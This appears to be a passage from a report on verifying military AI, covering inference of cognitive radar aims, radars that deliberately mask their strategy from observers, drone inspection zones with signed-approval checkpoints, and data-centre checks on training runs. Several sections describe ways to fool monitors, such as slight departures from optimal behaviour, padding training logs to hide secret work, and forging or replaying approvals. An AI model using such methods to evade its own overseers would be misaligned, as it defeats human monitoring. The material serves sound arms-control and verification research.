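For radar 1, U is the smaller of 0.5x + 0.25y and 0.25x + 0.5y, where x is the effort on A and y is the effort on B. For the response (0, 4), these sums are 1 and 2, so it scores 1. No other response could have scored higher in the first observation, because the budget limited 0.5x + 0.25y to at most 1.

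But x + y and x² + y² would fit the same data, so the observer recovers only a set of possible aims. The scores also have no natural scale, since doubling them all would not change which response is best.

The observer predicts the next response by working out which responses would be consistent with the record. Suppose the next prices are (0.2, 0.6). Radar 1's earlier response of (4, 0) would now cost 0.8, which is within budget, so a new response that uses the full budget must score higher than (4, 0). The new response must also have been over budget in the second observation, or the radar would have chosen it then. Only responses that spend more than 40 per cent of the budget on A meet both conditions. This prediction is loose, but further observations could narrow it.

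Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system has an aim and tries to estimate it. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a radar chasing a target through three-dimensional space while the target continually updates an estimate of what the radar is maximising. To test the estimate, the researchers used it to steer the radar and measured how well the radar scored against its true aim. Such an estimate is more specific than Afriat's set of functions, but the method guards less well against finding an aim where there is none.

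### Noise and the choice of probes

Real measurements contain errors, and one bad reading can make an optimising radar appear to contradict itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore turned the inequalities into a statistical test:

1. Find the smallest allowance, Φ, that makes the inequalities solvable with the measured responses when λₜΦ is subtracted from the left-hand side of each.
2. Simulate the measurement errors many times, and record the largest discrepancy they produce each time.
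3. Conclude that the radar is not optimising if errors alone would produce a discrepancy as large as Φ less than, say, 5 per cent of the time.

For radar 2, Φ is 0.5. If each measured number has a typical error of 0.1, errors would almost never produce such a discrepancy, so the observer can reject the idea that the radar is optimising. If the typical error is 0.5, they would produce one about 21 per cent of the time, so the observer can't reject that idea.

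The radar is therefore treated as optimising unless there is enough evidence against it. The test wrongly rejects an optimising radar at most 5 per cent of the time, but there is no guaranteed limit on how often it accepts a radar that isn't optimising. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could analyse errors in the probe or the response but not both together, and an observer in the field would probably face both.

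In their simulations with 50 random probes and perfect measurements, radars with three different utility functions all passed the test, while radars that responded at random failed with high probability. The researchers then simulated a radar dividing its time among three drones over 20 rounds, with a typical error of ten percentage points in each measured share. They compared it with a radar whose preferences changed at random every round. With random probes, the test wrongly accepted the radar with changing preferences every time.

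Improving the probes cut the rate of wrong acceptance from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, with the other error still held to 5 per cent. The probes consisted of 60 numbers. At each of 200 steps, an algorithm nudged every number up or down at random, estimated the error rate for that change and for the opposite change, and moved the probes towards whichever gave the lower rate.

An optimising radar would therefore pass at least 95 per cent of the time and the erratic one about 20 per cent, so a pass is roughly 4.75 times as likely from an optimising radar. An assessor who initially put the probability of optimisation at 10 per cent would raise it to about 35 per cent after a pass, and one who started at 50 per cent would raise it to about 83 per cent. On the scale suggested earlier for battlefield evidence, that is still low confidence.

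An observer would find even this hard to match, because tuning the probes took 40,000 trials, with two error estimates of 100 trials each at every step. The observer could not run that many trials against a foreign radar, and would have to tune the probes in simulation, using a guess about how a non-optimising radar behaves.

The guess matters because real radars don't change their preferences at random. An engineer could write a fixed rule in a few lines of code that puts all effort on the drone that is easiest to track, and the radar would pass because the rule maximises x + y. A rule that splits effort equally would also pass, because it maximises x times y. A pass therefore doesn't show that a radar uses machine learning or that no human is involved. Economists designed the test for people, and a competent operator who adjusted the radar by hand could pass it. To distinguish the operator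 from the software, an assessor would need other signs, such as reaction speed.

### Hiding the aim

An opponent who knows what a radar is maximising can predict its settings and jam it more effectively, so the owner has a reason to hide the aim. If the radar always responds in the best way, its true utility function usually satisfies Afriat's inequalities by a wide margin, and an observer who picks a function from the middle of the set that satisfies them will come close to the true one. The owner can instead program the radar to depart slightly from its best responses, so that the true function only just satisfies the inequalities. The true function is then at the edge of the set, and the observer's choice from the middle will be wrong.

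Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, calculated the smallest departures from optimal behaviour that would hide a radar's aim. They simulated 50 random probes and two radars, one maximising x + y and the other x² + y². Hiding the aim more completely required larger departures, but for the same degree of hiding, the second radar's departures were only about a tenth as large as the first's. The size of the departures needed therefore depends heavily on the aim, and an outsider who doesn't know the aim can't estimate that size.

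A fuller treatment, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), reports that a small deliberate loss of performance was enough to conceal most of the radar's strategy. In *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022), the observer applies a statistical test to noisy measurements. The radar alters its responses so that the test is likely to classify it as not optimising at all, again with only a small loss of performance. The 5 per cent guarantee then no longer applies, because it holds only if an optimising radar gives its best responses.

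The owner may care more about hiding the radar's limits. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider an observer who knows the radar's objective is a clear signal despite interference. The observer controls the interference to work out how much power the radar can use, and the radar conceals this by deliberately departing from its limit. In a simulation of 100 rounds, with pulses described by six numbers, the departure had to grow as the researchers increased the degree of concealment from 5 to 95 per cent. They also derived an upper bound on the chance that the concealment fails when the radar's estimate of the observer's actions is wrong.

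These results probably make hiding look easier than it is. The 2021 method chooses all 50 responses at once, so it requires the whole sequence of probes in advance, while a real radar would receive them one at a time. The owner must also guess which test the observer is using. An observer who keeps the whole set of possible aims, instead of picking one from the middle, is harder to mislead because the set still contains the true aim, but can make only vague predictions.

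However, the owner can hide the radar's aim in simpler ways than those in the papers. Armed forces already keep some radar modes unused in peacetime so that rivals can't record them. A radar could also pursue a false aim consistently whenever a suspicious drone appeared. Its responses would then pass Afriat's test, but the observer would infer the wrong utility function. The loss of performance would matter little in peacetime, and the radar could return to its true aim when fighting began.

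### Where the inference fails

With few observations, almost any set of responses passes the test. In the example, a radar that splits its budget at random, and whose responses are measured perfectly, passes about 89 per cent of the time with one observation at each of the two sets of prices. With ten at each, it passes about 3 per cent of the time. If the response is a single number, every increasing utility function fits, so the test is useless.

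The observer may also want to know the radar's estimate of the drone's position, which would indicate how accurate the radar's sensor is. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) shows that learning this estimate can be very slow. In an idealised example where the observer's estimate and the radar's each depend on the other, the variance, a measure of remaining uncertainty, falls inversely with the cube root of the number of observations. Halving it takes eight times as many observations, where ordinary tracking would need twice as many. The observer also has to estimate the radar's model of how the drone moves.

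A software update can occur before the observer has enough data. The two responses of radar 2 would make sense if its owner had updated the software between them, so that it valued A before the update and B after it. A sudden contradiction in a long and consistent record might warn an assessor of an update. Researchers have used related methods to detect changes in the behaviour of social media users. But the assessor would then have to stop using the old record for prediction and start a new one. A better sensor or a new operator could have the same effect as new software.

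A system with several aims causes a similar problem. Suppose radar 2 contains two functions, one dedicated only to A and the other only to B. If the function for A gets the whole budget in the first observation and the function for B gets it in the next, the contradiction disappears. Krishnamurthy describes a test for groups that allows for this. It could help show whether several radars are coordinating, if the observer can measure their total power and a minimum for each. He expects a similar approach to work for drones. However, the more aims the observer allows for, the less any record can rule out. Krishnamurthy notes that for games in general, in which each participant's best action depends on the others', the conditions may hold for any data.

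Probing becomes such a game when the owner knows about it. The owner may have the radar mask its aim, the observer may suspect this and change the probes, and the owner may anticipate the change. Krishnamurthy and colleagues excluded this case from their 2020 analysis as too difficult, and Pattanayak and his co-authors leave it for later work in both papers.

### Probing can look like an attack

Arms controllers and war planners would want the same information. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention that an observer who has inferred a radar's aim could predict the radar's actions and possibly deceive or jam it. The inspected state sees foreign drones repeatedly approach an air-defence radar, swerve, and record what the radar does, as they might before a raid, and it can't see the observer's motives. Tuning the probes may make them look more threatening, because the algorithm selects manoeuvres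 only for the information they yield.

States have used force against less active forms of intelligence collection. In July 1960 a Soviet fighter shot down an American RB-47 that was gathering radar signals over the Barents Sea, killing four of its six crew. Drones carry no crew, but a group of them can look like the first wave of an attack, and an automated defence might respond before anyone checks what they are doing.

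Announcing the flights in advance would reduce this danger, but the owner would then know when to mask the radar's aim. An observer could instead rely on ordinary air traffic and scheduled exercises, since Afriat's test can be used by an observer who knows the prices but does not set them. This would provoke nobody, but ordinary traffic may never produce the combinations of prices that expose a contradiction, and the observer would have to estimate the prices from a distance. Passive observation is still the better place for most assessors to start, because a vague description of a radar's aim is hardly worth the risk of a clash.

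There appears to be no public evidence that the method has worked on a fielded system. The results above come from simulations in which the researchers designed both the radar and the test. Industry has shown interest in the method. Krishnamurthy's work on the subject grew partly out of a collaboration with a radar company, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin helped to fund the research on masking. A convincing trial would need a real radar whose designers kept its aim from the observers. The observers would have to publish their predictions before recording the next responses, and those predictions would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the radar would behave as it had the day before.

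## Inspecting a weapon without reading all its software

An inspector who can examine a weapon in person has advantages over a distant observer, even if the owner refuses to hand over the full code. Cold War inspectors faced a similar refusal when they had to establish what kind of missile was inside a sealed canister without learning how its warheads worked.

### Counting warheads through a canister wall

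The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The inspection protocol, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, allows a permitted missile to have one stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned type. This is more exact than Fujimoto and Benz's description of the two missiles as "externally identical". The main difficulty at the bases was that the canister hid any differences between the missiles.

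The two sides agreed that inspectors could measure the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes this as the treaty's only check on the nuclear components. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter from an official history of the inspections, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each type and recorded benchmark readings, which Soviet escorts confirmed. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister with the benchmark. The missile counted as permitted if the readings differed by no more than 50 per cent; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings.

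Such a wide margin could work because three similar warheads give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so an SS-20 should have produced a reading about 200 per cent above that of an SS-25. A coarse measurement also suited the owner because it revealed little about the warhead's design.

Arms controllers call this arrangement managed access. The inspected state may shield agreed items while the inspector still checks the claim. The 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the rules in detail. Before the benchmark visit, the inspecting side had to bring in three detectors and sell one to its hosts, who had 30 days to study it and decide whether to allow that type. The hosts could also partly dismantle the other two. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American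 X-ray equipment could image only the second stage of an SS-25, plus narrow margins at each end. Soviet staff could shield the rest of the missile, and sensors on the railcar showed whether the beam had strayed. If an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

INF inspectors still saw the neutron data. Designers of later instruments tried to show inspectors only whether an object had passed or failed. Michael Hamel, of Sandia, lists one called the Trusted Radiation Identification System, in which a "trusted processor" compares the detector's readings with a stored template and reports only whether they match. This protects the warhead's design, but the owner now has to be sure that the processor isn't keeping a copy of the readings, and the inspector has to be sure that it won't pass a dummy.

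Hamel also cites a 2016 "zero knowledge" design by Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, which never records the secret. The owner preloads sets of detectors with counts that the inspector never sees. A genuine object adds just enough neutrons to bring every detector to the same expected total, so the result reveals nothing about the object's shape. To discourage cheating, the inspector chooses which preloaded set to use on the reference object and which to use on the object under inspection.

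### What could an inspector measure?

Neutrons were useful because the warheads inevitably emitted them. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, argues that machine learning lacks such physical qualities. A processor draws power and gives off heat whether it is recognising targets or compressing video, so detecting either does not show which task it is performing.

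An inspector might do better to confirm that something is absent. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the INF detectors under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. For an armed drone, inspectors would similarly confirm that its AI cannot reach the weapon. An inspector can use a meter to test whether a wire physically connects two circuits.

Memory capacity is also useful to know. Suppose the processor that releases the drone's missile has 64 kilobytes of memory. An image-recognition network of five million numbers, at one byte each, would need about 75 times as much, so it would not fit. Much smaller networks exist, and a crude rule such as "fire at the hottest object" takes almost no space, but an inspector could read a program that short.

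These measurements can only help establish which parts of the weapon the AI is able to control, which is what many of the promises about human control depend on. They don't show how good the AI is or what it has learned.

### Open and closed zones

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a set of methods for inspecting a weapon without reading all its software. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and weapon release, which often run their own programs. Mittelsteadt argues that an inspector needs to know only which of them can send commands to the weapon, contrary to the common view that the inspector would need all the software because any unread part might contain a hidden program that fires the weapon.

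His method divides the subsystems into verification zones, whose code and hardware inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed. The verification zones contain the functions that AI must not control. Inspectors presume that the quarantine zones contain AI, even if they do not, so the owner does not have to prove anything about their contents. The operating system, which coordinates the other subsystems and which few states would reveal, can stay closed too.

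The inspector then traces every instruction entering the open zone back to its source. If an order to fire can come from a closed zone, the owner's claim fails, because AI might be giving the order. The INF protocol similarly put the burden of proof on the owner in some inspections. If a covered object was large enough to be a banned missile, its owner had to show that it was not one, for instance by weighing it or lifting part of the cover.

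A drone has to pass some data between its zones, since its weapon needs the target's location. Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that checks every instruction sent to the open zone. It could accept target coordinates from a closed navigation system but reject an order to fire from the same source. Because the program does so little, inspectors could plausibly read and understand all of it.

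The owner of a drone that carries two missiles might promise that neither can leave the aircraft until a person has approved that launch. Mittelsteadt puts the weapon-release system in the open zone and fuel management in a closed one. The table applies his rule to the drone's other main components.

| Component | Zone | Finding that would count against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and target recognition | Closed | A route to the firing circuit that avoids the checkpoint |
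| Navigation | Closed | An ability to change the target after approval |
| Operating system and fuel management | Closed | An ability to rewrite the checkpoint |
| Radio | Closed | An ability to create an approval, not just relay one |
| Checkpoint | Open | Acceptance of a false, missing or expired approval |
| Firing circuit | Open | A second input that could launch a missile |
| Approval button and signing device on the ground | Open | An ability of other software to issue an approval |

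The drone's radio, for example, can stay secret even though it carries the most important message, the operator's approval. Its resistance to jamming may be among the drone's most valuable secrets, so the owner will want to keep it closed. But AI in a closed radio could forge an approval. The owner can prevent this with a digital signature, a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce. A device at the operator's station signs each approval, the radio passes it on, and the checkpoint checks the signature. Each approval also needs a serial number, a target and an expiry time. Without them, the closed software could store a genuine approval and reuse it an hour later against something else.

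The check in the last row of the table takes place at the ground station. If a program there can trigger the signing device, an approval can have a valid signature even though nobody made a decision. Inspectors therefore have to trace the signing device's trigger back to a physical button. They cannot tell from the equipment whether the person pressing it will think first.

### The visit

The inspectors start with a wiring diagram that the owner declared in advance, and pick a drone at random. The owner may cover the cameras and the radio. The inspectors follow every cable that enters the firing circuit, including power lines and the sockets that mechanics use for maintenance. They read the checkpoint's code and compare it with what is installed. The owner's technicians then send firing orders from each closed component, with dummy missiles on the wings, while the inspectors watch whether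 the checkpoint rejects them. Finally, a genuine approval should release exactly one dummy.

The most serious danger is an undeclared command path. A closed component could signal through a power cable, or a tiny receiver could be hidden inside the firing circuit. Inspectors who followed only the visible wires would miss both. To address this, the owner could put the firing circuit in a shielded metal box with a few declared connectors and let inspectors X-ray it, with limits on the image like those at Votkinsk. Filters on the power line would block hidden signals. These measures would narrow the remaining doubt from the whole aircraft to a small box.

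Separation in software is harder to check than a missing wire, though there is some evidence that it can work. In 2015, as part of a project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hackers tried to take over an unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They started with access to one part of its computer system but could not reach the flight controls. Engineers had proved mathematically that key parts of the software kept the components apart. However, the helicopter's owner wanted to keep the hackers out, while a treaty inspector has to consider that a weapon's owner might deliberately build in a way around the separation.

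If the inspectors find a route from a closed zone to the firing circuit, they have shown that this design cannot support the owner's claim. The finding does not prove that AI ever uses the route, which may exist for maintenance. A treaty should therefore keep the finding separate from an accusation of cheating and give the owner a chance to remove the connection.

The method works better for a missile-carrying drone, whose launch a checkpoint can control, than for a loitering munition such as the Lancet. The Lancet attacks by flying into its target, so its navigation software is part of the weapon. A checkpoint could require a person's approval before the warhead arms itself, but the closed software would still steer the munition after that, so the inspector could not confirm that it would hit the approved target.

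Existing drones would probably fail such an inspection even if their owners had nothing to hide. Mittelsteadt accepts that many current systems are too interconnected to divide in this way, and that forcing instructions through one point could slow them down. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually, in new designs. His precedent for slow compliance is the United States, which when he wrote was still destroying chemical weapons banned by a convention that took effect in 1997, and finished in July 2023.

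### Looking for chips

If an owner refuses to let inspectors read any code, Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting only the hardware. Many AI programs run on specialised chips that perform many simple multiplications at once. If the weapon-release system has no such chip, and nothing connects it to a subsystem that does, AI probably does not control it. Inspectors would see far less than by reading code, but Mittelsteadt warns that engineers should check what secrets the hardware might reveal.

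As with captured drones, inspectors who look for specialised chips can miss AI, because ordinary processors can run it too, only more slowly. Mittelsteadt replies that large and expensive weapons need fast reactions, so their owners will want specialised chips, and that a weapon too slow to be dangerous may not matter. He concedes that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. In 2021 he cited a forecast that specialised chips would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within five years, which would have made AI easier to spot. But manufacturers now put AI circuits inside the main processors of ordinary phones and laptops. Inspectors who find such a processor learn very little, since its owner may have bought it for other reasons.

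Mittelsteadt regards chip inspection as a first pass to identify systems that need a closer look. Inspection is more convincing in the open zone, where the owner can choose a processor with too little memory for image recognition. Inspectors would still need to check that the chip matched its label, perhaps by X-raying a few samples or testing them in a neutral laboratory.

### Keeping the finding valid after the inspectors leave

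In a successful visit, inspectors verify only one drone on one day. Mittelsteadt next proposes comparing hashes of the approved software across visits. He also imagines a device on the drone that would compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it to the inspectors. Broadcasting in wartime would reveal the drone's position, so it would probably report only at its base.

A drone could pass a hash check while running unapproved software. The replacement software could keep a copy of the approved program and compute the correct hash from that copy. Computer scientists have a partial remedy, which is to fill the unused memory with random data. Suppose the firing computer has 64 kilobytes of memory and the approved program occupies 20. The inspectors supply 44 kilobytes of random data, have the computer store them, and ask for a hash of its entire memory. To keep even one kilobyte of another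 program, the computer would have to discard one kilobyte of the random data, and it could then no longer compute the correct hash.

This works only if the inspectors know how much memory the computer has and it cannot get help from another machine during the test. They also need to watch it restart after the test, because the owner could otherwise load different software then. Secure chips that measure software as it starts could make such tests routine, if both sides trusted the chips.

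Legitimate updates also change the hash, just as a forbidden program would. Lamberth and Scharre worried that a rush of ordinary updates before a war would look like cheating. Dividing the drone into zones largely solves this problem. If engineers retrain the target-recognition network every week and revise the checkpoint once a year, a hash of all the drone's software will change at least 52 times a year, while a hash of the open zone will change only once. The owner can update the closed software as often as it likes, because the inspectors already presume that it contains AI. Before installing the annual revision of the checkpoint, the owner could give notice and let the inspectors read it.

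The owner could still replace the open hardware between inspections. Tamper-evident seals would reveal this at the next inspection, though perhaps too late. But physical separation can slow a violation. If mechanics need two hours to bypass the checkpoint on each drone, four crews would take 100 hours, or about four days, to convert a fleet of 200, while a software update might take minutes. Nitze's standard is to detect a violation in time to respond, so those four days could matter more than any improvement in the hash.

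Mittelsteadt considers obfuscation as an alternative. The owner scrambles a program so that it runs as before but nobody can understand it. The inspectors keep the scrambled copy for comparison. He cites a DARPA estimate that an expert could defeat the best available techniques in about a day. Even perfect scrambling would be a poor choice for targeting software, because a rival could still run the copy to test which camouflage deceives it.

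### Listening to the electronics

A computer emits faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, as it works. Intelligence agencies have long tried to recover secrets from these signals. Mittelsteadt would use them only to detect that something had changed, so inspectors would not need to know what the software was doing. After an inspection, a sensor on the drone would learn the patterns that the approved software normally produces. If it later picked up an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert the inspectors, who could return for another look.

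Mittelsteadt bases the idea on research funded by DARPA and published in 2019, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. That detection rate is encouraging, but a sensor that takes readings all day also needs a very low rate of false alarms. If sensors on 200 drones each took one reading a minute, and one reading in 10,000 caused a false alarm, inspectors would receive about 29 false alarms a day. Mittelsteadt lists several likely causes, including ageing circuits, nearby power lines and radar jamming. The sensor could be set to raise an alarm only after several unusual readings in a row, but it might then miss a short burst of forbidden activity.

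When engineers retrain a neural network without changing its structure, the processor performs the same sequence of multiplications with different numbers, so its emissions may hardly change even if the drone now attacks a different kind of vehicle. A hash would detect the retraining at once. The sensor is better suited to catching an extra program that the drone runs alongside the approved one, which a hash of the approved program alone would miss.

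Owners would also have good reason to fear the sensor. Military equipment often has shielding to block these emissions, which can reveal encryption keys. An acceptable sensor would have to sit close to the open zone, keep no recordings and report only "normal" or "changed". Owners would want to buy one and take it apart, as the Soviet Union could with the neutron detector.

### Learning how to defeat the drone

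Even a well-managed inspection can expose weaknesses. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that greater transparency increases the risk of cyberattack. A rival who has read the checkpoint's code may find an error that lets it block every launch. Security engineers usually reply that a system should stay safe even when an opponent knows everything about it except the keys. The owner can follow this rule with a well-tested public design for the checkpoint and new keys after each visit. Mittelsteadt also expects states to keep their most secret technology out of the open zones.

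If a drone cannot fire without a signed approval sent by radio, an opponent can disarm it by jamming the radio. Inspections would confirm this vulnerability to the opponent. The owner would then have a strong incentive to bypass the approval check when a war began, and the opponent would know this too. Such inspections are therefore better at reassuring rivals in peacetime than at predicting how the drone will behave after weeks of fighting.

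Mittelsteadt described his sensor and his hashing device as theoretical, and left it to engineers to find out whether they would work. Two allies could run the first useful trial without a treaty. They could build a drone with open and closed zones, let one team hide a forbidden command path in some copies, and see how often the other team found it.

### Starting before the weapon exists

Lueck, writing for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, concluded that once traditional methods were exhausted, the remaining option was to monitor AI during its development or deployment. Thomas Reinhold, a researcher at the same institute, and his colleagues look for control points across the whole development process. For the missile-carrying drone, these could include collecting the training images, training the system, testing it before approval, installing the software and making each later update.

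Inspectors using this wider approach could answer questions that Mittelsteadt's inspector cannot answer by tracing wires. Training images might show that engineers were teaching a network to recognise people as well as vehicles, and test records might show how often it confused the two. But the owner would expose the material that the closed zones protect, including test records that show where the network fails.

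Inspectors also have to tie evidence from development to the weapon in service. If they had watched the training of a harmless network, they would need its hash and a reliable way to recompute it on the drone. Otherwise the owner could train a second network elsewhere and install that instead. The two approaches therefore work better together for armed drones. Targeting aids such as Maven have no firing circuit to isolate, so an inspector who wanted to judge their advice would have to start with the data, the training and the tests.

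## Checking data centres while the workload stays secret

Data centres hold much of the evidence about how a state trained a large model, and for a military model that evidence is usually classified. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether inspectors could confirm specific facts about the computing without obtaining the secrets. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed when it was published. It covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

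They divide the task into four questions: whether the operator did the computing it declared, whether the declared model complies with the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the state has other chips. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the whole scheme has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat.

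### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | What it observes | Hardware both sides must trust | What the operator exposes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Code, data and models inside the chip | The AI chips themselves | Little, if the chips report only a verdict | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
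| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps and the computers that analyse their data | Samples of traffic, kept on secured machines | Needs new hardware and unsolved analysis |
| Power and other sensors | Electricity use, heat, electromagnetic signals | The sensors and a separate cluster for recomputing | Patterns of use, plus selected data on the secured cluster | Needs unsolved analysis and many sensors |
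| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | None | Whatever the agreed questions cover | Ready to use |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | None | The same, plus possible slips | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can collect | None | Outside the operator's control | Already in use |

The most exact checks use security features built into the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets a program work on data that the machine's owner cannot read. A chip with both could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

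Those parties wanted the pilot to work, but a rival state may control the chips, the building and perhaps the chip designer. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own versions of these technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps do not rely on the AI chips, but they must handle enormous amounts of data. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between the whole cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. Inspectors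 would have far fewer places to watch, but the proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might report a violation. Under one design, the operator regularly sends all relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control, so that the operator cannot tell who reported something. An armed force would find this hard to accept for a classified project. It also vets its staff, tells each person only part of what the project involves, and can imprison those who disclose secrets. So the layers that are closest to ready are likely to be the least reliable for military work.

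### Checking one training run

The first step is to count the chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of AI chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Nvidia, the largest maker, shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate.

The operator then commits to a log. Suppose it trains a declared model on 5,000 chips for 100 days and saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, about every 86 seconds. This divides the run into 100,000 segments. As training proceeds, the operator gives the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and of the data and code it used. After that, the operator can't change the log without the inspectors noticing.

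After the run, the inspectors choose 1,000 segments at random and recompute them on a small cluster that they supply and guard, while the operator controls the room and everything that leaves it. For each segment, the inspectors confirm that the files match the hashes, load the opening checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. They have to allow a margin because chips can behave a little randomly, so the results may differ. Fifty similar chips could do this in 100 days.

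Suppose the operator secretly used the whole cluster for 7.2 hours to train a targeting network and filled the gap with 300 invented segments. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 300 are left out is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one. The table assumes that they recognise every false segment they recompute.

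| What the operator did | False segments | Chance of detection, 1% recomputed | Chance of detection, 10% recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted the cluster for 7.2 hours | 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Diverted the cluster for 43 minutes | 30 | 26% | 96% |
| Joined two different runs together | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Trained the network on undeclared chips | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the third case, the operator presents parts of two genuine runs as a single run. Only the segment at the join is incorrect, so random checks will probably miss it. Inspectors could instead apply a test that needs little computation to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's numbers. The operator could also write "training" code that copies finished numbers hidden in the data. Recomputing such a segment would match the reported result even though no training had taken place. Baker and colleagues suggest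 several defences, including a random order for the training data and tests of whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw last. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments, and new tricks may defeat them.

### Finding unexplained computing

A truthful log may still be incomplete, so inspectors also have to compare the declared computing with what the operator's chips could have done. In the example, 5,000 chips running for 100 days provide 12 million chip-hours, enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁵ calculations if each chip runs at its peak of 10¹⁵ a second. The declared run used 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 30 per cent of that maximum. If the inspectors believe that competent engineers would have achieved 40 per cent of the peak, the run should have needed only about nine million chip-hours, which leaves three million unexplained.

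The operator may have trained something else in that time, or its engineers may have been inefficient. Baker and colleagues note that chip utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and programming. They suggest that inspectors could help an honest operator reach the expected efficiency, but a military operator would be very unlikely to welcome foreign engineers.

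This uncertainty gives the operator a better way to hide its targeting network. The secret work took 36,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The operator could keep the log accurate, instead of inventing 300 segments, and make each of the 100,000 segments appear to take about a quarter of a second longer than necessary. Recomputation would find nothing wrong, and no estimate of efficiency is precise enough to expose the difference. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to an operator that falsifies its log.

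Power readings could reveal larger deceptions. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, and the building's electricity use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator claimed to be running only finished models, the program detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using a meter taking at least two readings a second.

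They then tried eight ways of hiding the training, but only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, it also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If these results hold in real data centres, a passive meter could make secret training expensive as well as risky.

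A state could still claim that its chips were doing other heavy computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Inspectors could ask to recompute part of a claimed simulation, but a weapons laboratory might consider its simulations even more secret than its AI.

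### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

Recomputation requires the operator to bring its secrets into a room with inspectors nearby. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a dealer claims she can tell a genuine coin from a forgery that looks identical to everyone else, but does not want to explain how. A customer holds both coins behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If she were bluffing, she would guess correctly half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. The customer does not learn which coin is genuine or what gives the forgery away, because he already knew whether he had swapped them.

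Software can do something similar for statements about secret records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the idea to treaties that would count individual warheads, including the short-range ones that past treaties left out. The American and Russian governments already track their warheads in national databases. Under the proposal, whenever a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, its database would issue a commitment, a code that fixes the new record without revealing it. The commitment mixes in secret random data because a record may contain only a warhead number and one of a few hundred sites. If the code were a plain hash of the record, a rival could compute the hash of every combination until one matched.

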